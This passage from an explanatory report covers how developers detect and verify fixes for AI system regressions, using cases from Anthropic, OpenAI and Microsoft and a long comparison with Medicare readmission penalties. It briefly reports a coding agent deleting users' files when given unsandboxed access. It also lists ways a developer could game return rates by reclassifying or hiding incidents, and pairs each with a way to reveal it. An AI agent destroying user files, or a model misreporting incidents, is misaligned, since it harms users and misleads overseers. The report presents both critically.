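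The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random together. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026. Between 4 March and 16 April, the company lowered the coding agent's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, and the combined effect looked like a general decline. Splitting returns by version, platform and date can separate such overlapping causes.

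The engineers measured the effect of the prompt by removing lines from it and running a broader set of tests than before. One test showed that the instruction to write less caused a 3 per cent drop, and the engineers then withdrew that instruction. Lowering the reasoning effort was a deliberate choice to make the agent faster, so a search for bugs would not have identified it as a fault.

How people run a system can matter as much as its version. After reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given the Codex coding agent full access to their computer without a sandbox to limit what the agent could reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). Grouping returns only by model version would not have revealed this pattern.

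It is harder to tell when a supplier has changed a model. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, point out that a supplier may change a model's training, instructions or filters within a few hours while keeping the model's name. Developers can send the supplier the same set of requests every day and keep the answers. If the answers shift when the developers have changed nothing, a change by the supplier is the likely cause.

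An investigation that finds no clear cause may still have missed one. After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's Tibo (2025) reported shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, but no single large problem, in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. A user, johnzfitch, says in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he later traced one fault to a release from before that investigation, and that OpenAI fixed it in January 2026. This is one user's account, and it doesn't show that the fault he traced explained the earlier complaints.

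### Replaying old cases

Engineers can test a suspected change by running saved requests through both the old and the new version. They should replay ordinary requests as well as reported failures, because a set of only the new version's failures will make the old version look better than it was.

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new version fails more often than the old one on the same requests | A change to the system made it worse |
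| Both versions fail more often on recent requests than on earlier ones | The work has become harder |
| The old version now fails on requests it used to handle | Something outside the version has changed, such as a supplier's model or documents |
| None of these | The fault depends on live conditions, or more incidents are being reported |

If the old version fails on old requests, the engineers can repeat the test with a saved copy of the documents. In the earlier example, a supplier renamed the fields that held revision dates. The assistant would pass with the saved documents and fail with the current ones, which would rule out the model and the prompt as the cause.

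Comparing the versions request by request makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 12 of 400 requests fail only on the new version and 3 fail only on the old one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Repeating each request several times gives a clearer result.

Automatic checks can mark a better answer as a failure. Murphy and Underwood imagine a test that asks how many legs humans have and expects the answer "two". A newer model might add that some people have one leg or none, and the check would reject its answer.

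Replays can also miss faults that depend on earlier events. Anthropic's bug with deleted reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so sending single requests would never have triggered it. Engineers need to replay whole sessions, using test copies of the tools so that the replay doesn't place real orders.

### Did an earlier repair fail?

Each past repair should have a test that recreates the conditions of the original failure. If that test fails on the version that first contained the repair, the repair never worked. If it passes there but fails on the current version, something has undone the repair, as when the engineers in the eight-ticket example restored a faulty unit converter. If it passes on both, the new incident probably has another cause, or the test is too narrow.

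A repair can also expose a fault that an earlier one was hiding. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Before removing a workaround, engineers should test the system without it under many conditions.

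### What causes severe incidents in AI services

The finding that people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents comes from Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from its other cloud services. They then read a smaller set of severe incidents in detail, though company policy kept them from publishing how many.

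In Microsoft's other services, people reported only 13.7 per cent of incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, which made up 11.0 per cent of their reports, compared with 3.8 per cent for the other services' monitors. One reason may be that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for incidents in other services. The paper doesn't define the unit, and it gives the ratio as 1.83, although these averages imply 1.72.

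Among the severe incidents, 49.8 per cent involved slow or unavailable service, 35.7 per cent involved failed deployments and 14.5 per cent involved invalid output. One symptom could have several causes. For example, a model could produce gibberish because of a faulty graphics processor, and engineers might easily blame the model.

One kind of cause could also have several kinds of fix. The table pairs each cause with the fix that seems to match it.

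| Cause | Share of incidents | Matching fix | Share of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Infrastructure fix | 12.1% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Code fix | 7.6% |
| Customer's incorrect use | 14.1% | Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Operator's error | 12.7% | – | – |

The remaining 57.3 per cent of fixes were improvised steps (22.4 per cent), recovery without intervention (19.7 per cent) and rollbacks (15.2 per cent). Engineers under pressure restored the service first and may have corrected the code later. A team that closes its record once the service recovers could leave the fault in place and have it recur. The record should therefore have separate dates for restoring the service and removing the cause.

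These shares depend on two researchers' judgement. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of about 0.9, but they repeated the labelling several times and reported the best round, so the figure probably overstates how much they agreed.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers.

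| Failure class | Incidents | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 (60%) | Timeouts; exhausted computing resources |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates; faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operational | 6 (4%) | Problems during releases; badly set alerts |

Engineers needed an urgent code or configuration change in 28 per cent of the incidents. In 48 per cent they only monitored the system. Many of those faults may have been temporary, but they took up engineers' time and could still count as returns.

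Both studies mainly describe services that were slow or unavailable. A company whose assistant gives outdated advice would probably find more faults in its documents and prompts. The studies also use different categories, so their percentages can't show whether causes changed between 2024 and 2025.

### Testing a repair

The first test of a repair is a *regression test*, which recreates the conditions of the original failure to check that it hasn't come back. For the maintenance assistant, engineers would save the pump question, the old manual and the version that gave the wrong torque setting. They should first confirm that the test fails on that version, since a test that passes both before and after the repair can't show whether the repair worked. They should also add similar questions about other pumps and valves, in case the repair works only for the original question.

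Checking the repair of a fault that appears only sometimes takes many test runs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017), a programming textbook, considers a test that fails 1 per cent of the time. It takes about 458 runs without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a repair has helped. If engineers can design a test that triggers the fault 30 per cent of the time, 13 runs are enough. However, those 13 runs show only some improvement. Showing that the failure rate has fallen tenfold, from 30 to 3 per cent, would take about 150 runs without a failure.

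The next step is a *staged release*, in which a small share of users gets the repair first. In 100,000 requests, a new fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear about 100 times. A fault that affects one in 100,000 would appear once on average, and 37 per cent of the time it wouldn't appear at all. A staged release therefore protects users from common new faults but can't show that the repair has removed a rare one.

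Murphy and Underwood note that the test may also take longer to give a reliable answer than the release schedule allows, because a model's behaviour depends on what users do, which changes over time. The test group also has to resemble ordinary users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal trials missed all three of its 2026 problems partly because its staff used different builds from the public. The company now plans longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that could affect quality.

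Once everyone has the repair, developers can compare return rates before and after. Suppose there were 9 returns in the 600,000 requests before a repair and 3 in the 600,000 after it. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the 12 returns would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and three or fewer would fall in the second about 7 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a 94 per cent fall to a rise of about a third. If exposure or case mix differs between the periods, developers should make the chance of a return falling in each period proportional to its expected count.

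### Why returns fall after a bad month

Teams usually make repairs after a bad period, and bad periods are partly bad luck. The next period will tend to be better even if the repair does nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a system averages 4 returns a month, and its developers overhaul the prompt after any month with 8 or more. If the true rate never changes, about 5 per cent of months will reach that threshold. Those months average 8.7 returns, and the months after them average 4. An overhaul that has no effect would therefore seem to cut returns by 54 per cent.

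The best way to tell how much a repair helped is to use a comparison group. Suppose 20 copies of the assistant cross the limit in the same month, and the company repairs ten of them, chosen at random, and leaves the others until the following month. If returns fall from 8.7 to 3 in the repaired copies and to 4 in the others, the repair accounts for only 1 of the 5.7 fewer returns. With only ten copies in each group, even that difference could be chance. Delaying a repair is acceptable only for minor faults.

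When everyone needs the repair at once, developers can compare the number of returns in the months after it with the number expected from a fixed baseline, leaving out the months that triggered the alarm. With a longer series, they can also check whether returns were already falling before the repair. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* uses this kind of design, called an *interrupted time series*, to study hospital deaths after CUSUM alerts. The design compares the level and trend before an event with those after it, though another change at the same time could still make the result misleading.

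Ranganathan and colleagues report that one affected customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72 per cent in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March, after engineers changed how their platform kept connections open during long requests. They checked that no other repair or expansion overlapped with the change, and say that other customers saw similar improvements. But they chose this customer as an illustration and show only two months, so some of the fall could be a recovery from an unusually bad February.

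### What a lack of repeats can show

After a successful repair, the same cause should produce no further incidents. Developers can interpret a count of zero using the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper 95 per cent limit for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no faults. If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. This is about 5 per cent when *np* is 3, which for 300,000 requests means a fault rate of 10 per million.

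If a fault used to occur 10 times per million requests, its absence from the 300,000 requests after a repair does not show that the repair worked. It is at best borderline evidence that the rate has fallen at all, because even a useless repair would be followed by 300,000 requests without the fault 5 per cent of the time.

| Requests without a repeat | Upper 95% limit per million | Chance of no repeat if the rate is still 10 per million |
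|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 600,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | Practically zero |

The developers would need three million requests without a repeat to show that the rate had fallen by at least nine tenths. That result would give an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that, in drug safety, treating the limit as an estimate can make side effects that nobody observed look more common than they are.

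The rule applies only to incidents that people detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If only one in four incidents reaches the developers, 300,000 requests provide as much evidence as 75,000 with full reporting, and the limit rises to 40 per million.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact version of the rule to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. It adds two conditions. Testers must fix the sample size in advance or use a method that allows for early stopping, and the cases must be independent. For example, 300,000 requests from one workshop with one set of manuals are weaker evidence than the same number from fifty workshops.

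One repeat in 300,000 requests would raise the limit to about 16 per million. If the engineers confirm that the repeat has the same cause as the original incident, they also know that the repair was incomplete, however low the rate.

Even a busy service can close a case too early. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, shows that the company had put measures in place for each of its 2025 faults by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. But according to its later account, the routing repair had reached its whole platform by 16 September, so for some users the company may have observed the repair for as little as a day.

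### Systems that change every day

When a system is updated often, each version handles few requests. If a company releases a new version every day and each handles 10,000 requests, a fault that occurs in 10 of every million requests will appear in about one version in ten, so developers can't tell from a single version whether the repair worked.

The company can instead pool all the versions that contain the repair. Over thirty days they receive 300,000 requests, which gives the same upper limit of 10 per million. Pooling assumes that the other updates don't affect the fault, so each version should pass the regression test before its requests count. If the engineers replace the repaired part, the count should start again.

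Engineers can find which update caused a new fault more easily if the company has kept the old versions. They test the middle version first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and keep halving until they reach the update. With thirty versions, this takes at most five rounds. If the test triggers the fault in 30 per cent of runs on a faulty version, 13 runs a round are usually enough to tell whether a version has it, for a total of about 65. This method works only if the fault began with one of the company's own updates and stayed in every later version.

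Another option is to keep a random tenth of users on a stable version for a month and compare them with the users who receive daily updates. The stable version must not contain a known dangerous fault. If neither option is practical, the company may have to release updates less often to learn whether its repairs work.

### Choosing a response

The company often has to act before it knows the cause. The responses below run from the mildest to the most drastic.

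| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Incidents are minor and the evidence is weak | More users encounter the fault in the meantime |
| Restrict use | The excess is concentrated in one kind of work, customer or permission | Users lose a function; the fault may also exist elsewhere |
| Roll back | The rise began with a change that the developers can undo | Old faults may return |
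| Withdraw | Severe harm is possible and no narrower measure would prevent it | Users go back to whatever they had before |

Developers can estimate how many more errors will occur if they keep watching instead of acting. If the assistant gives 20 wrong torque settings per million requests and handles 100,000 requests a week, about six more will occur during a three-week investigation. That may be acceptable if technicians check every setting, but not if a single wrong setting could bring down a crane. The company should also decide in advance what further evidence would make it act, or it may keep watching indefinitely.

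In the example with 11 torque returns when 4 were expected, restricting use seems best. The company can suspend torque advice and leave the rest of the assistant running, since returns there are no higher than expected. Similarly, OpenAI's finding about deleted files suggests limiting full access rather than withdrawing the whole model.

A rollback is fast, whereas a new model can take months to build and, according to Murphy and Underwood, even a new prompt may need days or weeks of testing. A rollback also helps identify the cause, since a fault that disappears after the rollback and returns with the update almost certainly came from the update. Anthropic rolled back a change even for one model on which it couldn't reproduce the fault. That precaution makes sense when the old version is known to be safe and the lost improvement is small.

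A company may be unable to carry out some responses itself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. They distinguish staff who correct or stop individual outputs from developers who retrain or redesign the system and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. A company that rents its model can't retrain it or restore a version that the supplier has deleted. It can restrict or withdraw its own product or change supplier, and it should decide beforehand who has the authority to take these steps.

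Withdrawal, like the halts at AI laboratories in 2026, stops new incidents but also ends the system's benefits. Suppose the assistant gives 30 dangerous torque settings per million questions, while technicians who look up the same settings in paper manuals make 100 such errors. Withdrawing the assistant would more than triple the number of dangerous settings, so the company would do better to keep it running and have a second person check each setting.

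## What hospitals learned from readmission rates

The methods above are based on the assumption that developers want an accurate return rate. If a company ties bonuses or contracts to the rate, its staff also have a reason to lower it even without reducing incidents. American hospitals have had a similar incentive since October 2012, when Medicare, the public insurer for people aged 65 and over, began paying less to hospitals with too many readmissions. In this comparison, the hospital corresponds to the developer, a discharged patient to a released system, and a readmission to a return.

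### Which admissions count

A readmission is an unplanned admission to any acute-care hospital within 30 days of discharge. Medicare's readmission rate was 17.6 per cent in 2005, and those readmissions cost about $15 billion.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, counts readmissions for any reason. A pneumonia patient who comes back with a broken hip counts, so hospitals are blamed for some events they could not have prevented. Counting only readmissions with the same cause would reduce this problem, but people would have to agree on the cause, and a hospital could lower its rate by recording a different one. CMS counts only readmissions within 30 days because later ones depend more on patients' own circumstances and their care outside hospital.

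Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, selected patients the way CMS did. They left out people who discharged themselves against medical advice, people transferred to another acute hospital, and people who were alive but had less than 30 days of follow-up. They also used CMS's rules to exclude planned readmissions, such as a scheduled second operation. A further stay for the same condition within the 30 days did not start a new count, so a patient who came back on day 10 and again on day 25 would normally add one readmission.

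### From a ratio to a penalty

CMS compares hospitals using the *excess readmission ratio*, which it calculates separately for each condition. It starts with a model of each patient's risk:

log-odds of readmission = hospital's effect + effects of the patient's age and illnesses

The *expected* number of readmissions is the sum of the patients' readmission risks if an average hospital had treated them. The *predicted* number is the same sum calculated using the hospital's own estimated effect. The ratio is the predicted number divided by the expected number.

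The predicted number of readmissions comes from a *hierarchical* model, which treats hospitals' effects as draws from one common distribution and shrinks small hospitals' results towards the average. The predicted number can therefore differ from the number of patients who came back. Suppose a hospital has 200 heart failure patients, of whom 40 are expected to return and 50 do. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1.25. If hospitals' effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log-odds scale, the predicted number is about 44 and the excess readmission ratio is 1.10.

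CMS then compares the ratio with the median for similar hospitals. It multiplies any excess by that condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments and adds up the results across conditions, with a small correction to keep the programme's total savings unchanged. If the median is 1.00, the excess is 0.10, and if heart failure brings in 5 per cent of the payments, the hospital loses 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 per cent. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the cut applies to the base payment for every patient in traditional Medicare, including those with other conditions.

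The rules changed for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

| Element | Rule from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, bypass surgery, planned hip or knee replacement |
| Patients | Traditional Medicare and, for the first time, Medicare Advantage (private plans that Medicare funds) |
| Period measured | Two years, previously three |
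| Smallest hospital included | 25 eligible discharges for at least one condition |
| Comparison | Median ratio of hospitals with a similar share of low-income patients |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of base payments |
| Next addition | Sepsis, affecting payments from October 2029 |

CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) notes that Medicare Advantage now covers more than half of beneficiaries. The earlier penalties therefore left out a large and growing share of patients. Hospitals will also get confidential sepsis results for two years before those results cost them money.

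About 83 per cent of eligible hospitals (2,358 of 2,832) pay a penalty, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from an association of hospital finance staff. The share is more than half, even though hospitals are compared with a median, because a good result for one condition doesn't cancel a bad result for another. If results were independent, a hospital measured on three conditions would have an 87.5 per cent chance of exceeding at least one median.

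The penalised hospitals lose an estimated 0.48 per cent of their payments on average. The penalty has no control limit, so a hospital just above the median loses a little money even if chance could easily explain the difference. This rule is tolerable for a small payment adjustment but would make a poor alarm.

### Did readmissions really fall?

Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) found that the rate fell from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015 for the conditions first targeted, and from 15.3 to 13.1 per cent for other conditions. The smaller fall for other conditions could mean that hospitals improved discharge for everyone, or that something unrelated to the penalties was also lowering readmissions.

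The timing suggests the programme had some effect. Khera and colleagues used about nine million hospital stays from 2006 to 2014 to estimate monthly risk-adjusted readmission rates. For heart failure, the rate was flat until the announcement, then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month. The fall slowed to 0.022 points a month once the penalties began in October 2012. Rates for heart attack and pneumonia followed a similar pattern, so hospitals seem to have responded most strongly to the prospect of a penalty.

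The size of the fall depends on whether one adjusts for risk. The last column below is the sum of the researchers' monthly trends from mid-2006 to mid-2014.

| Condition | Unadjusted rate, 2006 | Unadjusted rate, 2014 | Unadjusted fall (points) | Risk-adjusted fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% | 16.0% | 2.9 | About 2.7 |
| Heart failure | 23.0% | 21.4% | 1.6 | About 3.0 |
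| Pneumonia | 17.4% | 16.5% | 0.9 | About 2.1 |

For heart failure and pneumonia, about half of the adjusted improvement does not appear in the raw rates. It comes from a rise in patients' recorded risk over the period. For heart attacks, patients' recorded risk fell, and the adjusted improvement is slightly smaller than the raw one.

Patients may have become sicker, or hospitals may have recorded more of the illnesses that patients already had. *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2018) attributed about 63 per cent of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions to increases in recorded severity. Hospitals need not have done this deliberately, because Medicare also began processing more diagnosis codes per claim in 2011. Recording more diagnoses lowers the readmission ratio whether or not hospitals intend it. The reverse happened at the English hospital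 trust described earlier, where staff recorded fewer diagnoses and the death ratio rose.

Hospitals could also treat a returning patient without admitting them. A patient who spends a night in a hospital bed "under observation" is officially an outpatient, so the stay doesn't count as a readmission. Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent for the targeted conditions. If every extra observation stay had replaced a readmission, that would explain more than half of the 3.7-point fall in readmissions. However, readmissions didn't fall most at the hospitals where observation stays rose most, which is evidence against large-scale substitution.

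CMS has a separate set of measures, called *excess days in acute care*, that count the days a patient spends in the emergency department, under observation or readmitted during the 30 days after discharge. Hospitals therefore gain nothing on these measures by keeping returning patients in the emergency department or under observation instead of readmitting them. CMS reports the measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and is adding diabetes, but the readmission penalties don't depend on them.

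### The dispute over deaths

The most serious criticism of the penalties is that some patients who should have gone back to hospital stayed at home and died. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million Medicare hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The death rate within 30 days of discharge was already rising among heart failure patients. After the penalties began, the increase from one period to the next was 0.25 percentage points larger than before the programme. For pneumonia it was 0.40 points larger, while the rate for heart attacks did not rise. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, which could mean that hospitals were turning people away or that more patients were choosing to die at home.

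Khera and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from similar data. They found that heart failure deaths after discharge had started rising in 2007, three years before the announcement, and that neither the announcement nor the penalties significantly changed the trend. Several of them worked at the Yale centre that CMS had hired to develop a readmission measure, so they had some stake in the answer.

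For heart failure, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Khera and colleagues estimated that the monthly rise in deaths grew by 0.006 points after the announcement, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that adds up to 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.45. An increase as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues reported falls well within that interval. For pneumonia, the results do conflict, because Khera and colleagues estimated that the rise in deaths slowed after the announcement.

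Both teams had to assume what would have happened without the programme, because neither had a group of American hospitals that was exempt from it but similar in every other way. Wadhera and colleagues compared changes between successive periods, whereas Khera and colleagues extended a straight-line trend.

The doubts about recorded severity affect the mortality results too. The death rate after discharge for heart failure patients rose from 7.4 to 9.2 per cent before risk adjustment, but the monthly trends imply an adjusted rise of only about 0.6 percentage points. The adjustment was right if patients were in fact sicker, in which case more of the fall in readmissions was also real. But if hospitals were merely recording more illnesses, the adjustment removed part of a real increase in deaths, so it is hard to dismiss the fall in readmissions as a coding effect and still trust the adjusted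 death rates.

Khera and colleagues also found a change in deaths during the hospital stay, though they don't stress it in their summary. These deaths had been falling for both heart attack and heart failure, but the declines stopped after the announcement and resumed once the penalties began. The change after the announcement was statistically significant for both conditions, though it isn't clear why a programme about discharged patients would cause it.

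*Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, a 2023 paper on Australian heart failure patients, still described the debate as ongoing. The evidence doesn't establish that the programme killed people, but it is too imprecise to rule out harm on the scale alleged.

### Why a death can improve the rate

A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. Statisticians call death a *competing risk* because it prevents the event they want to count. *Pain Treatment Strategy and Readmission Rates for Medicare Beneficiaries Post-Acute Ischemic Stroke* therefore measures the time to death alongside the time to readmission.

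Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 heart failure patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 250 | 210 |
| Died without being readmitted | 60 | 100 |
| Readmission rate | 25% | 21% |
| Readmitted or died | 31% | 31% |

Hospital B has the better readmission rate because 40 more of its patients died before they could return. Patients who die stay in the denominator and count as not readmitted. Adding deaths to readmissions removes B's advantage but still makes the hospitals look equally good, because the combined rate counts a death the same as a readmission. The figures for deaths and readmissions need to appear side by side.

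This effect is large enough to matter in heart failure. If every additional death between 2006 and 2014 had replaced a readmission, the 1.8-point rise in the death rate would explain the whole 1.6-point fall in the unadjusted readmission rate. If those patients would otherwise have been readmitted at the average rate, the rise would explain about 0.4 points of the fall.

Readmissions can also stay level while survival changes. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared heart attack patients within the same hospitals. By the penalty period, the death rate among Black patients was 1.5 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends, while the rate among white patients was about as expected. Readmission trends did not clearly differ between the two groups, though the margin of error was about 2.6 percentage points either way.

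### The same patients at different hospitals

Readmission rates would be of little use if they reflected only how sick or poor the patients were. In *Hospital-Readmission Risk*, Krumholz and colleagues (2017) tested whether they did by following people treated at more than one hospital.

Researchers split a year of Medicare admissions at random into two halves. They used the first half to rank hospitals by risk-adjusted readmission rate and divide them into four groups. In the second half, they looked for patients who had been admitted twice with similar diagnoses, to hospitals in different groups. They split the data so that they would not test a hospital's rank on the same admissions that produced it.

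The same patients were readmitted 2.0 percentage points more often after a stay in the worst group of hospitals than after a stay in the best (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.5). Their income, family and most long-term illnesses would have been much the same for both stays, so the hospital itself probably made a difference. Differences between groups closer in rank were smaller and could have been due to chance.

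This is the best evidence that a return rate contains information about quality. It supports distinguishing the best quarter of hospitals from the worst quarter, but not penalising one hospital for a rate slightly above the median. People who use two hospitals in a year may also differ from other patients.

Better risk adjustment might separate hospitals more finely, but readmissions are hard to predict. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* reports that traditional models often score between 0.63 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. This means that, given one patient who returned and one who didn't, such a model assigns the higher risk to the patient who returned about 64 per cent of the time. Much of this unpredictability is luck that averages out over many patients. But an unmeasured cause biases the comparison if it is more common at some hospitals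 than others, and poverty is the obvious candidate.

### Should the expected rate allow for poverty?

A patient who can't afford medicines or has nobody at home to help may be readmitted even after good hospital care. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, add that people on low incomes may be less willing to continue treatment after discharge. If the expected rate doesn't account for these factors, hospitals in poor areas, which have the least money to spare, are fined for conditions they don't control.

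The argument against adjusting for income is that it sets a lower standard for poor patients. Suppose 25 per cent of poor patients return, compared with 20 per cent of better-off patients. If the model includes income, a hospital can readmit a quarter of its poor patients and still have a ratio of 1.0. Those patients may return because they have no one at home, or because staff explain their medicines badly or discharge them too soon. If the cause is poor care, the adjustment hides the failure the programme is meant to find.

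The two sides disagree about how much of poverty's effect on readmissions comes from the hospital's own conduct, which is hard to settle with national data. Comparing poor and better-off patients within one hospital doesn't settle it either, since staff may treat the two groups differently.

Congress chose a compromise, which CMS has applied since the 2019 fiscal year. CMS leaves income out of the risk model but sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who qualify for both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It then compares each hospital with the median for its group. A hospital with a ratio of 1.03 would pay a penalty in a group with a median of 0.98, but not in one with a median of 1.04.

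Penalties are now similar across the groups. In the 2026 fiscal year, the average was 0.33 per cent for hospitals with the highest proportion of these patients and 0.35 per cent for those with the lowest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. Similar penalties are fairer, but they can't show whether care is equally good. If every hospital with many poor patients discharged them too early, the group's median would rise and most of the hospitals would pay no more. The compromise at least leaves the original ratio intact, so anyone can still see that a ratio of 1.03 is above average.

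The maintenance assistant poses the same problem when some workshops have poor manuals. The company could set a higher expected number of returns for those workshops, since it didn't write the manuals. But if the assistant should have warned technicians that a page was unreadable, the company would be excusing the assistant's fault by adjusting for scan quality. It would be better to publish the ratio without that adjustment and separately compare workshops that have similar manuals.

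### Where the comparison with AI holds

A developer under pressure could use methods much like those available to hospitals. Researchers have measured changes in hospitals that correspond to the first two rows below, though those changes were not necessarily deliberate gaming. The other rows describe possibilities.

| In a hospital | At an AI developer | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording more illnesses per patient | Labelling more requests "complex" | The adjusted rate falls while the raw rate doesn't |
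| Keeping returning patients under observation | Handling incidents as customer support | A count of all work that incidents cause |
| Delaying an admission until day 31 | Leaving a report unopened until the window closes | A cluster of returns just after the limit |
| Turning away people who need admission | Making incidents harder to report | An audit of a random sample of use |

These methods can greatly change the result. Suppose a team has 20 returns when 16 were expected, a ratio of 1.25. If it reclassifies six returns as support questions, the ratio falls to 0.88 even though no user is better off.

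Medicare limits some of this by restricting changes to the record. Hospitals have 30 days to check CMS's calculations, but they can't correct the underlying claims or add new ones during that time. A developer could similarly let teams dispute a return's classification but not edit the original ticket. Keeping the rate out of bonuses would help even more, since the hospital evidence suggests that even modest penalties change behaviour.

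The time limit for counting a return is as arbitrary in AI as in medicine. A patient who returns on day 31 is no healthier than one who returns on day 29, and a 30-day limit would have missed the maintenance assistant's unit error, which came back after 61 days. The choice of limit matters less when reports include the full distribution of times to return as well as the share within the limit.

Case mix is a problem in both fields, but developers can control for it more easily. Krumholz and colleagues had to find patients who happened to visit two hospitals, and no patient had exactly the same illness twice. A developer can replay the same saved requests on two versions of a system.

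A version that the company withdraws, like a patient who dies, cannot return again. If the company withdraws a version after one catastrophic failure, that version will look better when ranked by number of returns than one that stays in use and returns five times for trivial faults. Customers who cancel can also distort the rate, as described earlier. Developers should therefore report withdrawals and cancellations next to the return rate, just as hospitals' death rates belong next to their readmission rates.

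### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference is that one fault can affect every copy of an AI system at once. A hospital with 1,000 heart failure patients has close to 1,000 separate tests of its care, because one patient's relapse rarely causes another's. Comparing AI copies with their median, or with their current average on a funnel plot, would miss a bad update that harms them all equally. A regulator that compared companies the way Medicare compares hospitals would also miss a fault in a model that most of them rented from the same supplier.

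AI systems also change much faster than hospitals. A hospital's staff and procedures change gradually, so combining two years of discharges makes sense. A company that updates its assistant every week would release about 104 versions in that time, and a two-year ratio might not describe any of them. The delay between measurement and penalty would be an even bigger problem. According to HFMA, the first sepsis penalties take effect in October 2029, based on a measurement period from July 2026 to June 2028. Most AI systems measured in 2026 will probably be out of use by October 2029.

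CMS can learn what is normal from thousands of hospitals, but there are few comparable AI systems. To decide how far to shrink a small hospital's result toward the average, CMS needs to know how much hospitals' true rates differ. If it knew the true rates of 2,832 hospitals, it could estimate their standard deviation to within about 3 per cent. With the true rates of only five developers, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. It is therefore usually better to compare an AI system with its own past record than with its competitors' records.

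Finally, hospitals have a common record that AI developers lack. A hospital has to bill Medicare to get paid for a readmission, so it reports the readmission even when that makes itself or another hospital look bad. The bill identifies the patient, so CMS can attribute the readmission to the first hospital even when the patient goes to a different one. Medicare's files also contain dates of death. The reporting probability in the earlier formula is therefore close to 1 for readmissions.

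No organisation has records of AI incidents like the ones Medicare has of hospital stays. If the maintenance assistant gives a technician bad advice and the technician switches to a rival product, neither company records a return. Without Medicare's bills for both, researchers could not have argued about whether observation stays had replaced readmissions. An AI developer that moved its incidents from engineering to customer support would leave no such record unless it had decided to keep one.

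## How medical devices, vehicles and aircraft are monitored, and what AI law requires

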